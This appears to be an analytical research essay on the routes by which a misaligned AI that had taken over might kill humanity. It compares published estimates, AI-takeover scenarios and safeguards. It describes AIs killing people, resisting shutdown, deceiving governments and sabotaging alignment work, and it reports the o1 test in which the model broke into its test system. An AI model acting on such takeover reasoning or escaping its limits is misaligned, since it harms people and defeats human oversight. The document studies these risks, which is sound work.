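Food would be much harder to provide because lamps and plants together turn only 1 or 2% of electricity into something people can eat. Each person would need roughly 5 to 10 kilowatts of lighting, plus extra cooling to remove the lamps' heat. A shelter for a thousand people would need up to 10 megawatts for its lamps, which a small nuclear reactor could supply.

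People would have little time to build places where they could survive the heat. If energy use doubled every year, warming from waste heat would rise from less than 1°C to 12°C in four years. Even a huge building programme would save only a small fraction of eight billion people. Heat could therefore cause mass death without extinction.

Humans would go extinct only if every shelter failed. A shelter with a 99% chance of surviving each year has about an even chance of lasting 69 years, and a 5% chance of lasting 300. If ten such shelters failed independently, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one lasted 300 years. Their failures probably wouldn't be independent, because all of them would face the same heat and shortage of spare parts.

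In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans but keeps people alive in a shelter. That AI cares about people a little, and an indifferent one wouldn't build the shelter. Boiling the oceans would take about a thousand years even if industrial heat equalled absorbed sunlight and none of the extra heat escaped into space.

Greenblatt guesses that after a takeover by misaligned AI, industrial expansion would have a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. Like his other estimates, these cover cases where the AIs care a little about people. If AIs had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, he would expect everyone to die, most likely as a by-product of that expansion. But he also counts cases where AIs take apart the biosphere or the whole planet for materials, which would be the resource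 route.

By-products alone are less certain to kill the last survivors. The AI would have reason to stop the planet getting hotter once the heat began to damage its machines, so people in shelters would have to survive only as much heat as the machines could tolerate. They would be in more danger if the AI wanted the ground they were living in or the fuel for their reactor.

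## What it would cost an AI to leave people alive

An AI that keeps people alive gives up some share of the resources it could otherwise obtain. A strictly indifferent AI won't give up any share, however small, unless somebody else makes up the loss.

An AI that cares about people very slightly might spare them if doing so took a small enough share of its resources. The main published estimates of that share are around a billionth or less, and Yudkowsky's own figure for sunlight is that small. The argument is therefore about whether real AI systems would be strictly indifferent and what a slight preference would lead them to do.

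### The price of a delay

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources by killing people. Most of that gain is the time the AI would otherwise lose by keeping Earth liveable, a delay he guessed was "more like a month than a year".

An industry that pauses for a month reaches every later stage a month late, including the launch of its first probes to other galaxies. The only permanent loss is whatever moves out of reach during that month. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, that radius shrinks by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies a year pass beyond it.

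The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so shrinking the radius by a tiny fraction shrinks the volume by three times that fraction. A year's delay therefore reduces the volume by 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives nearly the same figure, one part in five billion, while arguing that humanity has no need to rush into space.

| Delay | Galaxies lost, on average | Share of everything in reach |
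|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.008 | 1 part in 2 trillion |
| 1 month | 0.25 | 1 part in 66 billion |
| 1 year | 3 | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| 3 years | 9 | 1 part in 1.8 billion |

At this rate, Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of two days to five and a half years. His guess of about a month falls well within that range.

The table assumes that the AI's probes travel at nearly the speed of light and that nobody else wants the galaxies. If rivals a billion light years away in every direction were expanding just as fast, and each galaxy went to whoever arrived first, the AI would lose about one part in 330 million of the galaxies it could otherwise claim by waiting a year, and one part in four billion by waiting a month. Ord also warns that these limits might not hold if the standard model of the universe's expansion is wrong.

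### Saving the planet, or only the people

An AI could spare people without preserving the Earth. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt separately estimates what an AI would give up to preserve the planet, to keep people alive in shelters, and to keep them only as uploads (digital copies of their brains).

The AI would give up the most by preserving the Earth, because it would have to do more of its growing in space. Greenblatt thinks this would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one. Even with a three-year delay, it would lose less than a billionth of what it could reach.

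For shelters, he suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then resume. He expects this to take less than a year and probably less than a month. Supplying power should be easier than moving people. Growing food under lamps for eight billion people, at 10 kilowatts each, would take 80 terawatts. That is four times humanity's present energy use, but only 0.4% of what an industry a thousand times the size of today's would use. If that industry doubled every year, setting aside 0.4% of it would delay its growth by about two days. Getting everyone into shelters within a month would mean moving about 3,000 people every second.

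Once people were safely inside, keeping them alive would take almost none of the AI's resources. Greenblatt estimates that eventually giving them an entire star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all the resources in reach. If a typical galaxy has a hundred billion stars, the AI would lose about 25 billion stars by spending a month moving people in, compared with the one star it would later let them keep.

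His estimate for uploads, about a trillionth, looks too low. In the comments, he says that the AI's main loss from uploading would be the delay while it rounds people up and scans them, and that this delay seems comparable to the one for shelters. A trillionth corresponds to a delay of only two days, in which the AI would have to scan 46,000 people a second. It could shorten the delay by starting before its industry became dangerous.

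Being uploaded might not count as surviving. One commenter pointed out that an AI could keep the copies paused forever, and another thought many people would find being uploaded more frightening than dying. Greenblatt agrees that a copy nobody ever runs is as good as dead, but expects that an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so, because running them would take so few resources.

All these estimates assume that the AI cares about people in particular. A commenter noted that if it cared just as much about whales and chimpanzees, looking after everyone it cared about would take many more resources, because it would have to preserve whole ecosystems or find a way to separate the animals from them.

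### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies to people who think superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc with its own radius R, while the sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is d, the distance from the sun to the Earth. The share that reaches Earth is

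πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3.0 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An AI that surrounded the sun with collectors but left a gap for Earth's sunlight would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's energy. A job that needed the sun's whole output for a year would take about a seventieth of a second longer. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't give.

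The real gap might have to be much bigger, because the sun isn't a point. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance, a gap that left the whole face of the sun visible from Earth would be over 400,000 kilometres in radius. It would let through about 14 millionths of the sun's light, most of which would miss the Earth. That is like asking Arnault for $2.3 million. More collectors beyond the Earth could catch most of the light that missed it, which would bring the equivalent back down towards $77.

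Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the exact amount. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but his wealth is very weak evidence that he would want to. Even if he gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. An AI that did want people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive, because all human bodies together run on only about one part in 200,000 of the power in the sunlight that reaches Earth.

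The analogy is a good answer to anyone who argues that an AI would spare people just because the solar system is big. It doesn't show that an AI that cared slightly about people would refuse to spare them, and Yudkowsky says it isn't meant to. He thinks nobody can use machine learning to make an AI care about people in the required way, but he treats that as a separate, longer argument.

People could keep their sunlight through trade only if they could use it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Once there were cars, horses could no longer do enough useful work to justify the resources they used. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but the more productive country may gain more by taking the other's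 land. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make its own hot dogs and buns and Sylvania needs 50, but with trade they need 25 and 45. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if taking Sylvania's land would save it three, Freedonia does better by taking the land.

The argument also depends on at least one AI continuing to collect energy after the first few gigawatts. Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He points to a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model got into the system running the test, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This suggests that training on hard problems can make a model persistent. But o1 only had to persist until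 it finished the task, which is different from wanting all the energy there is.

### Would a real AI care at all?

Christiano thinks it would be surprising if AI systems didn't care about people at all. He thinks humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have messy preferences, and sees many ways an AI could end up caring a little, in one direction or the other, about the civilisation that made it. He could see the chance of this being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

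Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. But in his reply to Christiano, he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. He doubts that this would help the humans who already exist. People trying to preserve nature might also redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and he thinks an AI that preserved humanity in the same spirit might produce a facsimile.

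A commenter on Greenblatt's post made a similar point about motives concerning the Earth. If an AI acts on its small preferences, these might include making the planet beautiful, curing cancer or filling it with intelligent life, and some ways of doing these things would kill everyone. Greenblatt replied that the AI could keep people alive elsewhere, using few resources, while it did what it liked with the planet. That works if the AI wants the planet for something, but not if it wants to alter the people.

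In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to use more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keep people alive. At Ord's rate, a delay of six and a half months would use up one part in ten billion. That would be plenty of time for shelters, if Greenblatt is right about how long they take, but not enough to save the Earth if that took a year.

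### Peaches and apples

An AI that cares slightly about people might still use no resources to keep them alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy to keeping them alive.

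An AI with the utility function U = G + wP gives every living person the same fixed weight w. It will delay for a month to save people only if they are worth more to it than the quarter of a galaxy it would lose by waiting. Having more galaxies doesn't make it more willing to wait, because it values its last galaxy as much as its first.

A shopper who gets tired of peaches will eventually buy an apple. If each peach is worth 10% less to the shopper than the one before, the switch comes after 44 peaches, when the next is worth less than 5 cents. Under some formulas, every concern gets a fixed share of the available resources. Suppose an AI ranks outcomes by (1 − s) log G + s log H, where H is the amount it uses for people and G is the amount it uses for everything else. It always does best by using the fraction s for people, however much it has. If s is a billionth, that share would cover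 a month's delay 66 times over.

The commenter accused Greenblatt of assuming something like this without saying so. Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. By slight caring he means being willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources for something, even after learning how much those resources could do. He calls the attitude in the fruit example a slight preference, and agrees that such a preference wouldn't save anyone.

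His examples suggest that the fruit comparison leaves out the fact that people, unlike apples, have wishes and can be wronged. He doubts that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their belongings when sparing them meant giving up so little. Likewise, a shopper who would never buy an apple might still walk around someone else's apple tree to reach the peaches.

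Greenblatt accepts, however, that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favour the people using some of it. One commenter estimated how much computing such an AI would forgo by keeping a person alive. If a kilogram of matter could perform 10³⁵ operations a second, and a person weighing 80 kilograms needed a hundred times that weight in supporting material, the AI would forgo nearly 10³⁹ operations for each second the person lived. The commenter equated this with about three billion years of computing on every computer that now exists.

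Another critic called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to set aside a fixed fraction of its wealth regardless of what that wealth could buy. He thought that applying this habit generally would damage the AI's abilities. That seems too strong, because an AI could pursue its goals ruthlessly and still have one that took a fixed share of its wealth. But the fruit example does show that an AI that cares a little won't necessarily spend a little. That conclusion requires a further assumption about how the AI weighs one thing against another. Neither side offered evidence from actual AI systems about which kind of caring would result from training.

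### Cheap after victory, expensive before it

The kind of tiny motive Greenblatt describes could prevent deaths from industrial expansion, which include most deaths by the resource and collateral routes. He doesn't expect it to prevent many of the deaths that would help an AI take over or stay in power, which belong to the obstacle route.

Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. Once it is securely in control, building shelters takes one part in 66 billion of its resources, so it builds them. But suppose it is still fighting for control, and killing most people would raise its chance of winning from 90% to 91%. Sparing them would then mean giving up 1% of what it hopes to win, which is ten million times as much as it is willing to give up. It would spare them only if killing them improved its chances by less than one in a billion.

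Greenblatt counts a motive as large if the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for it. An AI that would give up exactly a thousandth would still kill people in this example, because sparing them would take a hundredth. He thinks a motive could greatly reduce these deaths if it were one of the AI's main priorities. An AI willing to give up only a thousandth could therefore kill billions of people on its way to power and then take good care of the survivors.

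### When a cheap favour still doesn't happen

Greenblatt also describes conditions in which a tiny motive wouldn't prevent even the industrial deaths, such as when the AI is impatient. If an AI valued everything 10% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would make it lose about 0.9% of what it cared about, nearly 600 million times what a patient AI would lose. Even if it discounted the future by only about 0.001% a year, it would lose roughly one part in a million. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also be more willing to accept a deal from people and have less reason to take over, since much of what it stood to gain might lose its value before the takeover was finished.

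An AI could lose even more by sparing people if it were racing other AIs. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) finds that when two groups from the same species race to settle the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. Suppose two equal AIs both double their industry every two weeks, and one pauses for four weeks to put people in shelters. It restarts with a quarter of its rival's industry and might end up with nothing. If both paused for the same four weeks, neither would fall behind, and the loss would drop back to less than one part in 66 billion. An AI that cared slightly about people could still kill them because it didn't trust its rival to pause too, so people's survival could depend on whether the AIs can make such an agreement and check that the other side is keeping it.

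The AI might also never get around to sparing people. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely. The commenter who proposed the fruit example gave a reason to be less optimistic. Preserving the Earth would take many steps, and an AI only slightly inclined to do it could change its mind at each one. If it chose preservation one time in a hundred at each step, it would finish a five-step plan one time in ten billion. This assumes that the AI decides afresh at every step, which an AI capable of taking over the world probably wouldn't do.

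### If somebody else paid

Even a strictly indifferent AI might spare people if outside parties would pay it to. Greenblatt suggests that aliens whom the AI met later might pay it for having kept people alive. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Christiano imagines humans running simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and rewarding the ones that behave kindly. An AI unsure whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind. Greenblatt thought it about 75% likely that some form of trade would make it worthwhile to spend more than one part in ten billion of the AI's resources on people, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for something else. A sceptical commenter replied that other buyers might well want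 something else, such as a perfectly preserved frozen copy of humanity or a pleasant zoo designed for their own purposes. The AI wouldn't know which buyers existed when it had to decide, so it would do best to store people digitally and keep its options open. Greenblatt answered that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as death. But a buyer who wanted people to live well could revive them from storage later, so the AI would have little reason to keep them alive in the meantime.

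## Which route each published scenario relies on

Scenarios in which AI kills everyone often describe the weapon in more detail than the AI's reason for using it. But the route depends on the reason, so two scenarios with the same ending can rely on different routes. Some scenarios rely on one route for most of the deaths and another for the last survivors.

### The scenarios in outline

Bostrom's paperclip maker, the simplest scenario, relies on the resource route. As CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026) retells it, somebody designs a superintelligent AI to optimise paperclip production, and it turns all available matter into paperclips, including people, planets and stars. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, once described the same route in an essay that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He imagined an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way"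 and wipes people out in pursuit of another goal, since the resources people are using could serve most goals.

The middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review of the book, Sable kills humanity with an engineered cancer and targets AI researchers first. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the makers of a film version, adds that Galvanic gives Sable a large set of maths problems and that the pandemic comes in several waves.

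Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a prediction. In *One Extinction Scenario*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that a particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few choices, even if each seems plausible. A story that needs ten things to happen, each with an 80% chance, has only an 11% chance overall. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. They argue more generally that an AI would consume the Earth for resources.

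In the race ending of *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 after hearing that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. This goal includes gathering resources and eliminating potential threats.

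Agent-5 wins the government's trust and directs a rapid industrial and military build-up, while a Chinese AI does the same in China. By the end of 2028, the two countries' new factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs arrange a sham peace deal, under which a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them both. For a while, people get cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income.

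By early 2030 the robots have filled their industrial zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into places where people live and spends about three months building factories and solar panels around them. It then finds people "too much of an impediment". It silently infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers the diseases with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

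Critch and Tsimerman tell five stories, including the one in which a machine economy stops growing food. In another, a social media AI works out that people might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more capable AI, and the two AIs take over the internet and many of the world's robots. A large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept the new rulers and people who don't. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs have enough robots to run the economy without them. The AIs then harvest everything alive, including people, as fuel and building material for new carbon-based machines.

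In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano briefly describes a war between powerful AIs that need to develop quickly or take resources from people to win.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that a weaker AI might be able to start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking a launch order. The commenter thought several competing AIs would make this more likely, because each would have a reason to take over before the others did.

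| Scenario | What kills people | Route | Power the AI needs | When people die | What would break the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paperclip maker | The AI turns them into paperclips | Resource | Can rearrange planets unopposed | After takeover | People can still stop the AI |
| The story of Sable | An engineered cancer | Mostly obstacle | Can design and spread new diseases | Probably during takeover | The disease fails, or people stop Sable first |
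| Yudkowsky and Soares's general argument | The AI consumes the Earth | Resource | Far more than humanity has | After takeover | The AI cares enough to spare people |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Engineered diseases, then drones | Mostly resource | Controls governments, armies and a robot industry | After people have lost control | People have capable AIs loyal to them |
| Critch and Tsimerman's farmland story | Mainly starvation | Mostly resource | Many robots that outdo people at work, with no single ruler | After people lose political power | Governments keep land for food |
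| Critch and Tsimerman's harvest story | War, then harvesting | Obstacle, then resource | Controls the internet and many robots | During and after takeover | The AIs lose the war, or bodies aren't worth harvesting |
| Christiano's AIs at war | Loss of food and habitat | Resource and collateral | More than humanity, but no decisive lead over other AIs | After people lose control, while the AIs fight | The AIs agree to share or pause |
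| Nuclear war | Blasts and famine | Obstacle | Can deceive or hack armed forces, and has robots | During takeover | The AI can't rebuild afterwards |

The CNA commentary objects that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. It says a superintelligent AI would need planning permission for its factories, and campaigners would fight it in the courts and block the bulldozers. This is a good objection to an AI that is merely clever, but the AI in Bostrom's story has already overcome such obstacles. *AI 2027* describes one way this could happen. Consensus-1 has little trouble getting permission to build because trillions of dollars are at stake and it has already captured the government and the media.

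### Three that are hard to classify

The *AI 2027* ending is hard to classify because it describes people as an "impediment", which could mean that they fight the AI or that they live where it wants to build. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of staying in control, and by late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them. The AI Consensus-1 kills them in mid-2030, when it is running out of room. Most of the deaths therefore belong to the resource route.

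This doesn't explain why the AI kills the sailors in submarines, who take up no land. It might regard them as a remaining threat, since it inherits its values from AIs that wanted to eliminate threats. Their deaths would then belong to the obstacle route.

Consensus-1 isn't strictly indifferent, either. Its robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. Later, bioengineered creatures sit in offices and approve of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. These creatures resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. Soares suggested something similar, that an AI with a slight interest in humanity might preserve a facsimile. So the objection that a real AI would probably care about people a little is weaker against *AI 2027* than against the paperclip maker.

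In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that the biological attack would be far less certain to succeed if both sides had superhuman AI. He wanted individuals to have their own AIs that were explicitly loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied, in the discussion under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that in the race ending nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He said a small company might discover how in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI might sabotage the work. His reply keeps the story consistent, but makes it depend on every developer failing, including those outside the two leading companies.

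Sable is hard to classify because its first victims are AI researchers, which suggests the obstacle route, while the book's general argument suggests another motive. Researchers are better able than other people to recognise a dangerous AI or build a rival, but they don't use more land or food. The obstacle route less clearly explains why the AI would kill everybody else, since most people couldn't build a rival. The general argument would explain those deaths, because an AI that consumes the Earth kills whoever is left. That argument doesn't depend on the cancer plot, so finding the plot implausible doesn't refute it.

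In Christiano's war, the threat to each AI comes from other AIs. An AI that takes farmland to build weapons against a rival would leave the land alone if it were useless, and would take it even if the farmers were harmless or absent, so the resulting deaths belong to the resource route. If the AI instead wrecks the climate by building too quickly, the deaths are collateral damage.

### Scenarios from 2026

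Debate about these scenarios grew in September 2026, after several executives endorsed slowing AI development, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026). Much of the coverage concerned weapons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad dangers, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. The article explains how an AI might escape control, but not why it would then kill people.

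Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* covers a similar argument about how an AI would kill people. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, found it easy to imagine a smarter AI tricking somebody into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that an AI might make its own organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared this to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

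None of this shows which route a scenario relies on, because an AI could release a virus to clear people off land, to stop them resisting, or because it hated them. A deliberate plague does rule out the collateral damage route, since the AI would be trying to kill people.

Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* relies on the obstacle route. An AI might treat people as being in the way of its assigned goal and, for example, prevent them from switching it off. The article draws on an analysis in MIT Technology Review, where one contributor saw no realistic way for AI with current abilities to kill everyone.

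In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out what an argument that AI could cause human extinction would have to explain, including why people fail to stop the disaster and why nobody survives or adapts. They want separate support for each step, since evidence that AI could cause enormous harm isn't evidence that it could kill everyone. They deliberately avoid telling a detailed story.

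Several of the scenarios in the table don't meet this standard, because they describe mass death and would need another step to reach extinction. In the farmland story, *most* of the remaining people die. Christiano writes of billions of deaths and doesn't explain how a war between AIs would kill everyone. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter who had proposed that scenario conceded that his information was out of date. Two other stories do account for the last deaths, since the paperclip maker uses up all matter and Consensus-1 sends drones after the survivors.

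### Christiano's ranking

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between AIs. Weak AIs might also kill many people during the takeover, to carry out threats or because they have no other way to make people harmless. Or an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, being too impatient to delay its expansion, or disliking people. He considers all of these more likely than an AI that "literally doesn't care at all" and kills people for their resources.

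AIs also take people's resources in the war scenario he ranks first, so his ranking doesn't reject the resource route. He questions whether an AI would be completely indifferent to people. An AI fighting for survival might take people's land even if it cared about them a little, so the war scenario doesn't require indifference. In the scenario he ranks last, the AI has no pressing need for the resources, so even a slight wish to keep people alive could be enough to stop it.

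His category of conflicting preferences combines different motives, since an impatient AI can be indifferent to people while one that dislikes them is hostile. An AI that wants a data centre on Earth and nowhere else would kill people by the resource route, even though plenty of other planets are available.

Soares and Christiano therefore disagree less about what an indifferent AI would do than about how likely an AI is to be indifferent.

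### Greenblatt's three reasons

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt also gives three reasons people might die, but he divides them differently. AIs might kill people to take or keep power, the AIs' industrial expansion might kill people, or the AIs might actively want people dead or changed in ways that amount to killing them.

| Greenblatt's reason | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll | Route |
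|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share die | Resource and collateral |
| Taking or keeping power | 5%, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | About 25% of people, on average | Obstacle |
| Active wishes about people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths | None, because the AI isn't indifferent |

All these figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. If a takeover had a 20% chance, the chance of extinction by each route would be a fifth as large. Greenblatt puts the total chance of extinction at about 25%. If his three figures are independent, they combine to slightly less, 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) = 22%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

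"Industrial expansion" combines resource deaths, collateral deaths and the killing of people who are mildly in the way. Grouping them makes sense for his purposes, because the same small motive could prevent all of them, but readers can't work out from his 15% figure how likely the resource or collateral route is by itself.

An AI might acquire active wishes about people because they feature so heavily in its training. Such wishes fall outside the three routes. Greenblatt thinks they are unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. His definition of death includes an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. The approving creatures in *AI 2027* come from a similar wish, although in that story the AI kills the original people first.

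To estimate the risk from industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because somebody else will reward them for it. He first assumes a 20% chance that this motive isn't enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and works. He then lowers the 20% to 15%, because some AIs might have a much stronger motive, and allows for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people.

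In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. He said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change. It isn't clear whether the 25% refers only to industrial expansion. If it does, adding his other two causes would bring the total to about 32%.

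A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepted the form of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and that mostly because aliens might pay for people's survival. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with that figure leaves only about a one-in-ten chance that AIs would have a strong enough motive to spare people.

The reader's main argument is that a takeover would be evidence that the AI doesn't care about people. Making an AI care in a way that survives great intelligence would require a lot of alignment work to go right, and the reader thinks that if that work had gone right, there wouldn't have been a takeover. Greenblatt thinks a small amount of respect for other beings' preferences is reasonably likely to appear without any serious effort to produce it, as it did in humans. Another commenter replied that humans are only one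 example, and that minds with a different origin may have different desires.

A takeover would be evidence that an AI doesn't care strongly about people, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't care at all, because it could care about them a little and still want power more.

Greenblatt doubts that any of this should change what people do. He thinks a takeover would be terrible whether the chance of extinction afterward were 10% or 90%, because any survivors would have lost control of their future.

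### Is death overdetermined?

Soares is probably right to call human death "overdetermined" if the AI is certain to be both indifferent and powerful enough. The claim is much weaker when nobody knows whether the AI will be indifferent.

Suppose an AI has taken over and has no motive to keep people alive. Suppose also that the resource and collateral routes each have an 80% chance of killing most people, and the obstacle route has a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one route kills most people is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7), or about 97%.

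Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the AI has no such motive, and that even a slight motive would block all three routes. The resource route alone then gives a 40% chance that most people die, and all three together give 49%. Adding more routes could never bring the total above 50%, because they would all fail if the AI had the motive. Treating the routes as independent would give 69%, because it would count the AI's motive as a separate 50% chance for each route.

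The obstacle route may not depend on that shared assumption, because even an AI that cared slightly about people might kill them to win power. If the chance of that were still 30%, the total would rise from 49% to 64%.

| Chance that the AI has no motive to spare people | Resource route alone | All three, if slight caring blocks them all | All three, if the obstacle route survives slight caring |
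|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 87% | 90% |
| 50% | 40% | 49% | 64% |
| 15% | 12% | 15% | 40% |

The chances for each route are invented, but the left-hand column covers the range of opinion in the debate. The 90% roughly matches the view of the reader who thought AIs would probably not care, and the 15% matches Greenblatt's. The commenter who proposed the nuclear war falls in between, giving about a 50% chance that an AI reflecting on its goals would come to pursue only its strongest one, in which case a slight concern for people would disappear.

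An AI that cares slightly about people might still kill them as obstacles. This hardly matters in the top row, where the AI almost certainly doesn't care, but it matters a great deal in the bottom row, where the resource and collateral routes mostly fail and the obstacle route accounts for most of the remaining danger. So anyone who agrees with Greenblatt about motives has more reason than Soares to worry about the obstacle route.

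Even if the AI is certain to be indifferent, the routes are less independent than the example assumes. The resource and collateral routes both depend on industry growing enormously, so a shortage of materials that stopped this growth could prevent both. If these two routes always succeeded or failed together, the 97% would fall to 1 − (0.2 × 0.7), or 86%. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a safeguard that blocks one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but that anyone estimating the overall risk also has to examine the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

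The obstacle route also adds less to the chance of extinction than to the chance of mass death. In Greenblatt's original estimates, industrial expansion kills about 30% of people on average, and half of that comes from extinction. Struggles for power kill about 25% on average, but only a fifth of that comes from extinction. If the obstacle route had his 5% chance of killing everyone, and the other routes kept their 80%, the 40% in the bottom row would become a 19% chance of extinction, compared with 14% without the obstacle route.

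## Which safeguards work against which route

Most safeguards against an indifferent AI deal with only one of the three routes. A stockpile of vaccines, for example, could protect people from a disease but wouldn't feed them if an AI covered their farmland with solar panels.

### Goals an AI can finish

An AI with an endless goal always has a use for more land and energy. One remedy is to give it a goal it can finish, such as making 32 paperclips. Bostrom objected that it might keep expanding anyway, to become more certain that it had succeeded.

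Suppose the AI scores 1 if there are 32 paperclips and 0 if there aren't, and that checking the count with n machines leaves a 1%/n chance of a mistake. One machine leaves a chance of 1 in 100, and a thousand machines leave 1 in 100,000. Each extra machine reduces the chance slightly, so the AI always has a reason to add another. If its designers subtract a millionth of a point per machine, its expected score is highest with 100 machines, because each further machine loses more points than it gains by reducing the chance of a mistake.

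A penalty on resource use has to cover everything the AI could use. If it applied only to machines the AI owned, the AI could avoid it by getting somebody else to check the paperclips. The designers could instead let the AI accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. The AI would then have no need to expand, but a plan that covered the planet in paperclip inspectors would also meet that threshold, and the rule doesn't favour the smaller plan.

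The wording of the goal affects the obstacle route too. An AI that has to keep 32 paperclips in existence must guard them forever, including against people. If it only has to make them by Friday, it has nothing to protect after that, but until then it still has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

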